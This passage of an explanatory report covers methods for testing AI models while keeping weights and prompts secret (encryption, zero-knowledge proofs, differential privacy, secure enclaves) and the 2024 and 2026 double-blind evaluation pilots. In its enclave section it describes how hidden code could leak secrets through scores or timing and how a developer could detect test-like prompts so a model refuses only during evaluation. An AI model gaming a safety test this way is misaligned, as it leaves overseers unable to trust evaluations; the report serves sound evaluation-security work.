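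The toy example also shows why the method is slow. Suppose the evaluator encrypts 3 as 3 + 10 + 52 × 1,009 = 52,481, and the developer multiplies the two encrypted numbers together. Dividing the product by the key, 1,009, leaves a remainder of 416 (32 × 13), whose last digit is correctly 6. Multiplying by the encrypted 2 (37,365) again should give 12, with a last digit of 2. But 416 × 32 = 13,312 is larger than the key, so the remainder becomes 195 and the evaluator reads a 5. The random padding that hides the message grows with each multiplication until decryption gives the wrong answer.

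CKKS, the scheme that current language-model research uses, works on long lists of approximate decimals rather than single digits. It too allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers through a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers along the list, so researchers have to replace the exponentials, divisions and square roots in a language model with long polynomials.

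Fan and colleagues' system took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, roughly a paragraph, with Meta's Llama-3-8B on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) built for AI. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same type of chip. Eight chips reduced that to 25.3 seconds, less than four times faster, because parts of the calculation have to wait for one another. These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported just under 100 seconds to write each token with the same model.

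These systems lose little accuracy where researchers have measured it. You et al. found that the model's final values, once decrypted, differed by about 0.035% from those computed without encryption. Fan et al. left the accuracy of the full encrypted run blank in their results table, though their system predicted the expected next token in three repetitions of a single test.

Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption has two gaps when used for a safety test. First, the evaluator must trust the developer to run the right model, because encryption does not prove which calculation took place. Fan and colleagues assume a server that may try to learn the evaluator's data but still follows the protocol. Second, the developer cannot tell whether the prompts stay within the agreed test, and the evaluator can decrypt everything that comes back. If the server returns the model's final internal values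 instead of a finished answer, the evaluator gets the grey-box information that outsiders have used to work out a model's layer width.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. For a language model, the statement could be that a model with specific weights produced a given answer to a given prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer.

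To make such a proof, the developer has to turn the computation into equations. Take a tiny model that multiplies its input by a secret weight *w*, subtracts 30, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. With a weight of 7 and an input of 5, the intermediate values are *u* = 35 and *v* = 5, and the output is *y* = 5. The developer must show that it knows hidden numbers satisfying:

- *u* = *w* × 5
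- *v* = *u* − 30
- *y* × (*y* − *v*) = 0
- *y* ≥ 0 and *y* − *v* ≥ 0

The third line forces *y* to be either 0 or *v*, and the last line forces the correct choice. A cheating prover who claims that *y* is 0 satisfies the third line but fails the last, because 0 − 5 is negative. Modular arithmetic has no negative numbers, so the prover instead shows that each number appears in an agreed table of allowed values. If the table runs from 0 to 50, it excludes −5, which is 96 modulo 101.

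The tables also stop a cheat from replacing a number with another that is equal to it under the modulus. Modulo 101, for example, 35 and 136 are the same number, so a cheat could use 136 as the product of 7 and 5 without breaking the first equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for language models, therefore attaches limits to every equation so that numbers can never wrap round. It uses a prime of about two billion, and even then the sums inside a language model come close to wrapping round.

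There are too many equations to check one by one. Running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights involves about 600 billion hidden numbers. The prover encodes these numbers as polynomials, and the verifier checks the polynomials at random points. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if a dishonest prover commits to the wrong line modulo 101, a random point reveals the error with probability at least 100 in 101. Real systems choose from far larger sets of points. Solberg puts the chance of accepting a false proof at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

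Each of those checks reveals a little about the hidden numbers unless the prover adds random values to conceal them. Sable omits this step, so it is not a zero-knowledge system. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

An evaluator who receives a zero-knowledge proof needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not the developer or a chip maker. But the developer still reads the prompts, so zero-knowledge proofs alone cannot provide mutual privacy.

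Zero-knowledge proofs have become much faster to generate. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from Llama-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a specialised 2024 system, needed 388.3 seconds to prove a whole run of that model. Generating proofs on ordinary processors is still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds on 32 processor threads for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

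The largest step came in November 2026, when Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Anthropic's report gives 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same work.

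The 110 tokens include the text that the model reads. Solberg notes that, by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one new token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. According to Infobae, FlashProve cannot yet handle longer passages, it hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof could leak information about the weights.

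Both systems produce proofs for an adapted version of the model. Ordinary AI software uses rounded decimals, and small rounding differences, which depend on the chip's software and on which requests it processes together, can change an answer. A proof needs one exact answer, so Solberg and the FlashProve team each rewrote their models in whole-number arithmetic. Solberg reports that the top-ranked next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed at 13.7% of positions and scored 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that unless the developer also serves the whole-number version to customers, the proof covers a model similar to the product rather than the product itself.

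### Differential privacy

The methods described so far protect numbers during a calculation, but the published result can still reveal secrets. Suppose a model passes 742 of an evaluator's 1,000 prompts, then 743 after the evaluator replaces one. From the two scores, the developer can work out that the model failed the old prompt and passed the new one.

Differential privacy limits such deductions by adding random noise to the result, so that changing one prompt multiplies the probability of any published result by at most *e*^ε. Here ε is a privacy parameter chosen in advance, and *e* is about 2.72. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The noise needed depends on how far one prompt can move the result. In an average over 1,000 prompts, each scored between 0 and 1, one prompt can move the average by at most 0.001. The noise scale is that shift divided by ε, so with ε = 1 it is 0.001.

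With the usual Laplace distribution, noise on this scale moves the score by 0.001 on average and by more than 0.003 only about 5% of the time. The published score might be 0.741 or 0.744 instead of 0.742. That hardly matters, because a different random set of 1,000 prompts would typically move the score by about 0.014.

The privacy guarantee weakens as the evaluator publishes more results from the same prompts. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 100 scores with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Keeping the total at 1 would require adding noise on a scale of 0.1, or ten percentage points, to each score, which is too much for most tests. An evaluator therefore has to set a privacy budget, a limit on the total ε, before publishing the first score. The guarantee also weakens if several prompts contain the same secret, since a change in that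 secret affects all of them.

With differential privacy, whoever adds the noise can see the exact score. If neither side in a test should see that score, the noise has to be added before the result leaves the protected calculation, for instance inside a secure enclave.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave computes on readable numbers, but the hardware encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read them. The signed attestation report lets both sides confirm that only the agreed test program will receive their secrets. The developer can then send in its weights and the evaluator its prompts, and the program can release just the score. This covers input privacy and much of the verification, and with the right program it can cover the rest, but both sides have to trust the chip maker. Song's requirements include that the vendor's secret keys and firmware are secure and that the hardware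 resists indirect spying.

The speed of an enclave depends mainly on whether it includes a GPU. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, tested an enclave on Intel processors without one. A model with 14 billion weights produced 3.44 tokens a second there, about a twentieth of the 69.14 it produced on an unprotected GPU. The study is a poor guide to how much the protection itself slows a model, because the enclave and the unprotected processor must have differed in other ways. The 14-billion-weight model ran about half as fast in the enclave as on the unprotected processor, which managed 7.13 tokens a second, but the smallest model ran two and a half times faster in the enclave, and memory encryption cannot speed anything up.

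One workaround keeps the sensitive steps in the processor's enclave and sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models of 3 to 4 billion weights and ran them nearly twice as fast as a processor-only enclave. The GPU's owner can see whatever goes to the GPU, and when the researchers sent the intermediate values unprotected, an attacker could reconstruct the prompts with almost 80% accuracy. So they added noise based on differential privacy before sending the values, and the enclave removed the noise's effect from the results.

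Nvidia now sells GPUs that can work inside an enclave, and reports a slowdown of under 5%. The independent measurements above cover processor enclaves, so they do not test that claim. Nvidia's figure is plausible because the arithmetic inside the GPU runs as usual. Most of the extra work is encrypting data that travels to and from the chip, and a language model exchanges little data per token once its weights are loaded. Batan Arachchige and colleagues, however, expect GPU enclaves to be somewhat slower than the best unprotected GPUs, and complain that Nvidia has published few specifications.

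### The costs side by side

| Method | What ran | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | PUMA: a model with 7 billion weights and three parties, as cited in *From Models to Services* | About 5 minutes per token |
| Homomorphic encryption, reading | You and colleagues: a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B | 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight |
| Homomorphic encryption, writing | Yu and colleagues: Llama-3-8B | Under 100 seconds per token |
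| Zero-knowledge proof | FlashProve: Llama 4 Maverick, as reported by Help Net Security | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Proof without zero knowledge | Solberg: Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU; 41 to 50 times the running time across all tests |
| Enclave on a processor | Dong and Wang: 14 billion weights | 3.44 tokens a second, against 69.14 on an unprotected GPU |
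| Enclave with a GPU | Nvidia's own figure | Under 5% slower |
| Differential privacy | One average score over 1,000 prompts, ε = 1 | Almost no computing; an average error of 0.1 percentage points |

The units differ because the methods do different jobs, but their speeds can be roughly compared with that of an unprotected GPU. In Dong and Wang's tests, one produced 117 tokens a second from a model with 7 billion weights. Five minutes per token is about 35,000 times slower than that, and 100 seconds per token is about 12,000 times slower. The hardware differed, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

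Nvidia's figure could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. A GPU enclave that made a model 50% slower would still use about a fiftieth of the GPU time that FlashProve needs. Even the processor enclave, which runs at a twentieth of the speed of a GPU, compares well with the other methods.

### Why the trials have used enclaves

Speed is the main reason to use enclaves, but they also suit the way developers already work. An enclave can run a model with its usual rounded arithmetic, long prompts and normal software, while protecting both sides' secrets. Cryptography could do all of this only with a much smaller model or a much simpler test.

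Some simple tests would be affordable for a serious evaluation. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the model only has to produce one token per question. At the speed You and colleagues reported, a single H100 running Llama-3-8B could process 1,000 encrypted questions of 128 tokens each in about 26 hours. FlashProve could prove 1,000 answers to questions of 1,024 tokens each in under three hours, plus 39 minutes to prepare the model, but the evaluator would have to show the developer the questions.

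At close to 100 seconds per token, a single GPU would take about three years to produce 1,000 encrypted written answers of 1,000 tokens each. Many safety tests need longer answers than that, and tests of AI agents that write and run code need longer still. Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation would have to become thousands of times faster for cryptography alone to handle these tests.

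Computing on encrypted prompts would be even harder with larger models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. FlashProve's prover saves work by handling only that part. But the part used depends on the prompt, so a server working on an encrypted prompt could not identify it. The server would have to either reveal the choice or compute with all 400 billion weights, about 24 times as many as the model normally uses for a token.

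Researchers would also have to combine secrecy with proof, because the homomorphic systems assume an honest server and FlashProve's prover reads the prompt. A developer who had to prove that it had run the right model on an encrypted prompt would need both methods. If their slowdowns of 12,000 and 72 times simply multiplied, the combined slowdown would be more than 800,000 times. Stronger forms of multi-party computation can hide the data and detect cheating in one protocol, but they are slower than the version that already takes minutes per token.

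Finally, developers would have to offer customers the same whole-number model that they use in their proofs, or researchers would have to find a way to prove ordinary rounded arithmetic with less computation. Solberg built software to serve Sable's version, and with 32 simultaneous requests it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed version of the same model. Song instead leaves the model unchanged and proves only a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

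## How does a test inside a secure enclave work, step by step?

An enclave computes on decrypted data, so its secrecy depends on the hardware that shields the data and the software that handles it. Both sides have to check the hardware and software before they send anything in. *Double Blind Evals*, a 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues on tests of a Google model, gives the fullest account of how to do this.

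Trask and colleagues start with a problem that affects any rented computer. The cloud company that owns the machine could read a customer's data while the machine works on it, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return made-up results. Chip makers designed enclaves to prevent both.

### Secrets in the chip

The maker of an enclave chip, such as Intel or AMD, burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. From these numbers the chip derives a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, or if the maker mishandled the keys it uses to sign certificates, a forger could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave.

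The chip uses a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in the computer's working memory. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A technician at the cloud company who copied the disk or inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

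Large models also need a GPU, which is separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the processor and the GPU each have an enclave. The processor's enclave decrypts the data, re-encrypts it for the GPU and sends it over. The GPU has to switch off debugging features, such as memory dumps, that would let someone look inside its enclave. The 2026 tests paired an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100, so their users had to trust both companies.

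### Measuring the software

Encrypted memory prevents the cloud company from reading the data, but the program inside the enclave can still read all of it. If that program contains an instruction to copy the data to a stranger's server, the encryption won't stop it. Users therefore need to know exactly which software is running.

The software starts in layers. The firmware, the low-level code that runs first when the machine turns on, starts the core of the operating system. Further layers start the container runtime, a program that launches packaged applications, and then the application itself. Each layer measures the next before starting it, which means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.

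Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes the enclave service that the 2026 tests used. Confidential Space collects the hashes in a register that software can add to but cannot rewrite. In a toy version, the register starts at 0, and each addition multiplies the current value by 10, adds the new layer's hash and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Layers with hashes of 12, 45 and 33 take the register to 12, then 64, then 67. If someone alters the middle layer so that its hash becomes 46, the register goes to 12, 65 and 77, and the wrong final value reveals the change.

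In the toy version, the attacker could hide the change by also altering the last layer until its hash was 23, which would bring the register back to 67. Real systems mix the values with a cryptographic hash function, which makes it practically impossible to find a last layer that restores the register's original value.

Measurement has to cover settings as well as programs. BootHole, a flaw in a widely used start-up program, let attackers take over a machine by giving that program a doctored settings file. Confidential Space measures the settings file before the program reads it. An attacker could still alter the file, but the hashes would no longer match and users would know not to send their data. The machine's operator could also swap a file on the disk after the measurement, so the software reads each file once, then measures and runs that same copy.

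### What the user checks

When a user asks for proof, the chip signs the attestation report, which contains the hashes. Each of the report's other parts prevents a different kind of fraud.

| Part of the report | The user's check | The fraud it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It traces back to the chip maker's certificate | An ordinary computer posing as an enclave |
| Hashes | They match the software that the user expects | Altered software |
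| Freshness number | It is the random number that the user has just sent | Reusing a report from before a change |
| Public key | The user encrypts data with it | Forwarding a genuine report from another machine |
| Firmware version | It is no older than the user's chosen minimum | Old firmware with known flaws |

When the enclave starts, it creates the public key listed in the fourth row and a private key that never leaves the enclave. If a dishonest machine forwards a real enclave's report to get the user's data, the data will arrive encrypted, and only the real enclave can decrypt it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use the same method in a prototype on Amazon's cloud, where the developer and the auditor each encrypt their files with a key included in the attestation.

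Model files are very large, so a developer may prefer to encrypt the weights once, store them anywhere and guard only the short key that decrypts them. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a separate key-management service holds the key. The enclave sends its report to the service, which checks it and returns the key, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

The rule about who may have the key therefore needs as much protection as the key itself, because an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite the rule and collect the key without breaking into any enclave. The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but then it has to build a secure one.

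### Why anyone should be able to rebuild the software

A hash identifies software without showing what the software does. An evaluator could read all the source code, the version that programmers write, and still not know whether the enclave runs it, because computers run a compiled version called the binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever compiles the program could add something to it. An attacker who broke into the computer used for compiling could do the same without the builder noticing.

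With a reproducible build, compiling the same source always gives exactly the same file, so the evaluator can compile the program, hash the result and compare the hash with the one in the attestation report. A build that records the time of compilation isn't reproducible, because its hash changes every time. Most builds compile the program, pack it into a container and then pack the container into an enclave image, and every one of these stages has to be reproducible.

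An evaluator without the skill or time to rebuild the software can ask someone else to do it. All honest rebuilders get the same hash, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution, as Trask and colleagues note. This is a strong check if someone does the rebuild and someone competent has read the source. Without a reproducible build, users can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or rely on a version that a third party has vouched for. The operating system in the 2026 tests was open source, but outsiders could not reproduce its individual builds.

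### What users still have to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. In an enclave test, it includes the processor, the GPU, their built-in firmware, and every layer of software, including the application. A flaw in any of them could undo the protection, so designers remove whatever they can. If the operating system allowed remote login, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the hashes. Google Cloud disables remote login, and its operating system runs a single container and then stops.

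Users cannot rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, because the makers keep that code private. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because users already depend on the chip maker for the signature, and every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company cannot target one customer with a special version. However, a hidden flaw in the firmware would expose every customer at once.

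Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test separately on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more credible, but it also makes the prompts and weights less safe, because breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to leak them.

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantee. This holds only if the rest of the trusted computing base has no exploitable flaws. The protection is also weaker when the cloud company is the developer under test, as Google was in 2026, because the evaluator then relies on the chip makers to keep out the company with the most interest in the prompts.

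### Protecting two users from each other

An enclave protects a user from the owner of the machine. In a safety test, the evaluator and the developer share one enclave and do not trust each other. Hiding the evaluator's prompts from the cloud company does little good if the program inside the enclave sends them to the developer.

*Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Yao solved the problem with cryptography, an approach that led to multi-party computation. An enclave offers a simpler solution. One millionaire starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two numbers, announces whose is larger, deletes everything and stops. Both read the program, check the attestation report and then send in their numbers. Neither has to trust the other, because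 only the program they both agreed to will have access to the two numbers.

The answer itself still reveals some information. A millionaire with 5 million who turns out to be the poorer of the two knows that the other has more than 5 million. Yao accepted this because it follows from the result both wanted. He also pointed out that no protocol can stop people from lying about their own wealth.

Together, the two points create a problem if the program can run more than once. Suppose one millionaire's fortune is a whole number of millions from one to ten. The other could claim to have 5 million, see who is richer, then try again with a different amount. Four rounds are always enough to find the exact fortune. Similarly, an evaluator could run an AI test many times with slightly different inputs to learn more about the model than the developer agreed to reveal.

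The parties therefore have to approve how often a program may run as well as what it does. PySyft, the open-source software from OpenMined that managed the 2026 tests, attaches such rules to each piece of code. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, which documents an earlier version, describes one rule that allows code to run only on a named file and another that allows it to run only once.

### When the code is secret too

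The millionaires can read the whole program. In an AI test, each side may have to approve a program it cannot fully read, because the developer's inference code may reveal the model's architecture and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what the test is looking for.

Trask and colleagues propose a way round this. Any program is built from basic operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which are no secret. A developer's secrets lie in how it combines them. The developer can therefore hide the sensitive lines if the enclave certifies that they call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. For example, the list would include the operation in PyTorch, a common software library for AI, that adds two tables, but not the one that saves a table to a file. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way. A tool called syft-restrict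 checks the hidden lines.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers how a customer can run a stranger's program on private data without the program reporting back to its owner. One of its rules is that such a program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are under the same restrictions. The list of permitted operations applies that rule to individual lines of code. It blocks the obvious leaks through messages and files.

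Lampson also described leaks that such a rule does not block, including leaks through the program's legitimate output. Hidden code can use permitted arithmetic to disguise a secret as a result, and how much it can leak depends on how much the enclave releases. A score to one decimal place, such as 74.2%, has 1,001 possible values, enough to carry about one character of text. A developer's hidden code would need hundreds of scores to leak a single paragraph-long prompt, and the scores would be nonsense. An evaluator would need about 13 billion scores to extract a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each.

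Longer outputs are much riskier for the developer. A one-gigabyte results file could hold 500 million of those weights, so the visible part of the program should give the evaluator's code only the model's answers. Schnabl and colleagues let only one overall result leave the enclave, which makes this kind of leak very slow but gives the evaluator less to study.

Lampson's other leaks use side effects that nobody designed to carry messages. Hidden code could do needless multiplication whenever a prompt mentioned a particular virus, and anyone who could see how long the enclave ran or how busy it was would learn something about the prompt. Such a signal may be slow and noisy, but Lampson warned that a program can still send information reliably, however small the effect. He suggested either padding the work so that these side effects follow a pattern the customer has chosen, which wastes computing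 time, or accepting a small leak and limiting its size.

The bill for computing time can also leak information, because whoever pays it learns how much time the program used. That is a reason for the evaluator to rent the machine, although a developer that owns the cloud would still see the usage.

The list also has to be correct and enforced. An operation that seems harmless may contain a flaw, and the 2026 tests could not apply the list to all of Google's code. Approval by both sides cannot replace enforcement. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations, such as opening files, and without isolating it from the rest of the server. The 2026 tests used a later version. Schnabl and colleagues run the auditor's code and the model in a sandbox, which limits what any program inside it can do. This does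 not depend on checking every line of code, but the sandbox software has to be sound, and the results and running time can still leak information.

Finally, the list doesn't prevent hidden code from rigging the test. A developer could add a few permitted comparisons that detect test-like prompts and make the model refuse them. Lampson thought wrong results less troubling than leaks, because a cheated customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. Here the output wouldn't reveal the cheating, because a model that refuses every dangerous request looks exactly like a safe one.

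### The whole procedure

Suppose a developer has a model with secret weights and an evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts. The steps below follow the PySyft procedure in *Double Blind Evals*, with some details from other enclave systems.

1. The two sides agree on which model to test, what kind of test to run, what may leave the enclave and who will receive it. Each learns the other's general plan, but neither has shown the other any weights, prompts or code.

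2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. This host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. The host and the cloud company can see that the machine is running and how busy it is. They can also read the software image, so it must not contain secrets.

3. Each side sends the enclave a random number, gets back a signed report and makes the checks in the table above. Both see the same hashes. On Confidential Space, a Google service verifies the chip's report and issues a signed token. Users can check the token offline with a root certificate, as Google Cloud explains. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* also lists an Intel service that can verify reports from Intel machines. An evaluator testing a Google model has an obvious reason to prefer Intel's, but the 2026 tests relied on Google's.

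4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret asset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe these mocks as having the same format as the real asset but invented contents. The evaluator could write its code against a fake model, for instance, and the developer could test its code on fake prompts. Each side sees the other's format and nothing more. Google Cloud's example also has a rehearsal on mock data with a debug version of the operating system. Debug versions exist so that people can look inside, so neither side should send real secrets to one.

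5. Each side encrypts its secret asset and its code and uploads them to the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the result for the Google tests: the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts. Encryption does not hide the amount of data, though, so anyone watching the connection could estimate the size of the model.

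6. Each side downloads the other's code with the secret lines blacked out, along with the enclave's confirmation that those lines use only permitted operations. The developer looks for anything in the grading code that could reach the weights. The evaluator checks that the inference code passes the prompts only to the model. Both learn whatever the visible lines reveal. In the 2024 trial that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe, this included the model's whole architecture, because the software could not yet hide it.

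7. Each side sends its approval to the enclave, which will not run the code until it has both. The 2024 trial also gave the participants a shared log of every action, so each could see what the other had submitted and approved.

8. The enclave decrypts the weights and prompts in its protected memory, runs the model and applies any grading code. No person sees the weights, the prompts or the answers while this happens. The host and the cloud company can still see how long it takes.

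9. The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides chose in the first step. It could send a score to both. In the 2026 test by AVERI, the full answers went to AVERI, whose staff graded them, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. An evaluator who receives the answers ends up with ordinary black-box access.

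10. The host shuts the enclave down and the chip destroys the memory key, so nobody can read any encrypted data left behind. The developer still has its weights, the evaluator still has its prompts, and both can keep the signed report. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave also signs a record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the prompts, and publishes it in a public log. Anyone who later sees the score quoted can check which model and which test produced it, without seeing either.

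## What have the real trials shown?

OpenMined has tried this procedure in two pilots. In 2024 it rehearsed with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), using harmless stand-ins for the secrets. In 2026 two evaluators used it to test a commercial Google model with unpublished prompts. The enclaves worked in the basic sense that the agreed tests ran and the right people received the results. But neither pilot produced a public safety score, and the participants wrote nearly everything published about them.

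### Earlier trials with one secret

OpenMined began in 2017, and much of its early work dealt with how outside researchers can study data that a company won't hand over, a simpler problem than mutual secrecy. It lists Twitter, Microsoft, Meta, Reddit and the US Census Bureau among its partners. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta also gave PySyft early funding or support, so they had an interest in its success.

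Another early supporter was the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand and France launched in 2019, after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, to get governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. It worked with OpenMined on recommendation algorithms, which choose what social media users see next. This work and the 2024 rehearsal are Beers and Toner's two case studies of privacy-enhancing technologies in real oversight work. OpenMined also worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, on a study of a non-public training dataset.

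In projects like these, most of the secrets belong to one side. A social media company has to protect its users' data, but a researcher can usually show the company the question and the code. The work uncovered mundane obstacles that OpenMined thinks academic research on these technologies has largely overlooked. Two organisations have to connect without opening new holes in either firewall. They may have conflicting rules about which systems to trust, and one may update its software before the other.

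Medical researchers came closer to keeping both the model and the test data secret. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking industry consortium MLCommons, tests medical AI models on patient data without the data leaving the hospital. Trask and colleagues (2026) cite a related project that evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space. Google's claim to a "world's first" is therefore narrow, because it covers only tests that protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's closed benchmark.

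### The 2024 rehearsal

The rehearsal simulated a test in which Anthropic would keep its model secret and the UK institute would keep its biology questions secret. In place of secret material, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the institute hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset.

Each organisation kept its asset on its own servers, in what PySyft calls a Datasite, which shows outsiders the mock version. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, so neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the hardware. Before any data could move, both organisations had to approve the connection and change their firewall rules to let in traffic from each other and from the enclave.

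A researcher from either side could then write the test in Python against the mock assets, using any outside software packages. The researcher attached rules about what the code could take in, what it could release and when it could run. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code and the rules. The result went only to the researcher who started the run.

With everyone on a single call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Drawing up and approving the computation took 96% of that time. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the result took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds.

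### Why agreement took longer than computing

During the call, participants had to understand what the code would do with each asset and judge whether the rules were strict enough. They could also check the attestation report themselves. Trask and colleagues write that the rehearsal process exposed people to a lot of technical detail. Participants asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read its certificates.

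The 96% figure is mostly due to the small size of the test, as a 2019 model needs almost no time to process five rows. A serious test might need 1,000 written answers of 1,000 tokens each. One GPU would take nearly two and a half hours to produce them one after another, at the speed Dong and Wang measured for a model with 7 billion weights. The computer would be busy for five times as long as the call lasted.

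Computing time costs little, though, and the computation can run unattended. Reaching agreement takes the attention of people who understand both the code and their employer's secrets. An enclave cannot decide for them what counts as a secret or who may see the result, or judge how much the other side could infer from it.

The call probably also left out the slowest part, which is getting each organisation's internal approvals. The organisers listed approval time as one of their measures, but they published only durations from the call itself. Lawyers and security staff had less to worry about with GPT-2 than they would with real secrets. After the 2026 tests, Trask and colleagues again named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, but did not say how long these took. The evidence that agreement is the bottleneck is therefore one timed call and later testimony from people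 who went through the process with real assets.

### A real model and unseen prompts

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests with real secrets, together with OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, and then the Singapore institute tested it.

AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, which tests how a model responds to prompts about hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons also keeps a reserve to replace prompts as they become less useful. The pilot used prompts from the reserve that no model had processed, including some on cyberattacks, hate speech,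 and chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Representatives of AVERI had helped define the benchmark's hazards, but the people who wrote the prompts worked under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. The Singapore institute brought a private set of prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The participants have published little else about that test.

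The AVERI test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single 80 GB H100. Google streamed the model's uncompressed weights into the enclave, where its serving software ran the model and received the prompts through a channel between programs on the same machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. OpenMined says the Singapore test kept the same information from each side as this one did.

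Grading by hand made this test simpler than the full procedure. AILuminate normally uses a group of AI models to grade answers, so AVERI's results would not be directly comparable with the benchmark's published grades. Grading by hand also meant that AVERI did not need to bring secret grading code into the enclave. The test therefore probably provides little evidence about whether a developer would approve evaluation code that it could not fully read.

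### What the public learned about Gemini

The public learned from the pilot only that the test could take place, and nobody published a safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own report on the pilot by Carly Tryens, AVERI gave Google a confidential report on its model with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. Trask and colleagues describe the method but don't say how many prompts AVERI used.

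A published score would also have needed careful reading. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no "critical safety weaknesses". Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts differ from what real users type. Results also vary with the choice of prompts.

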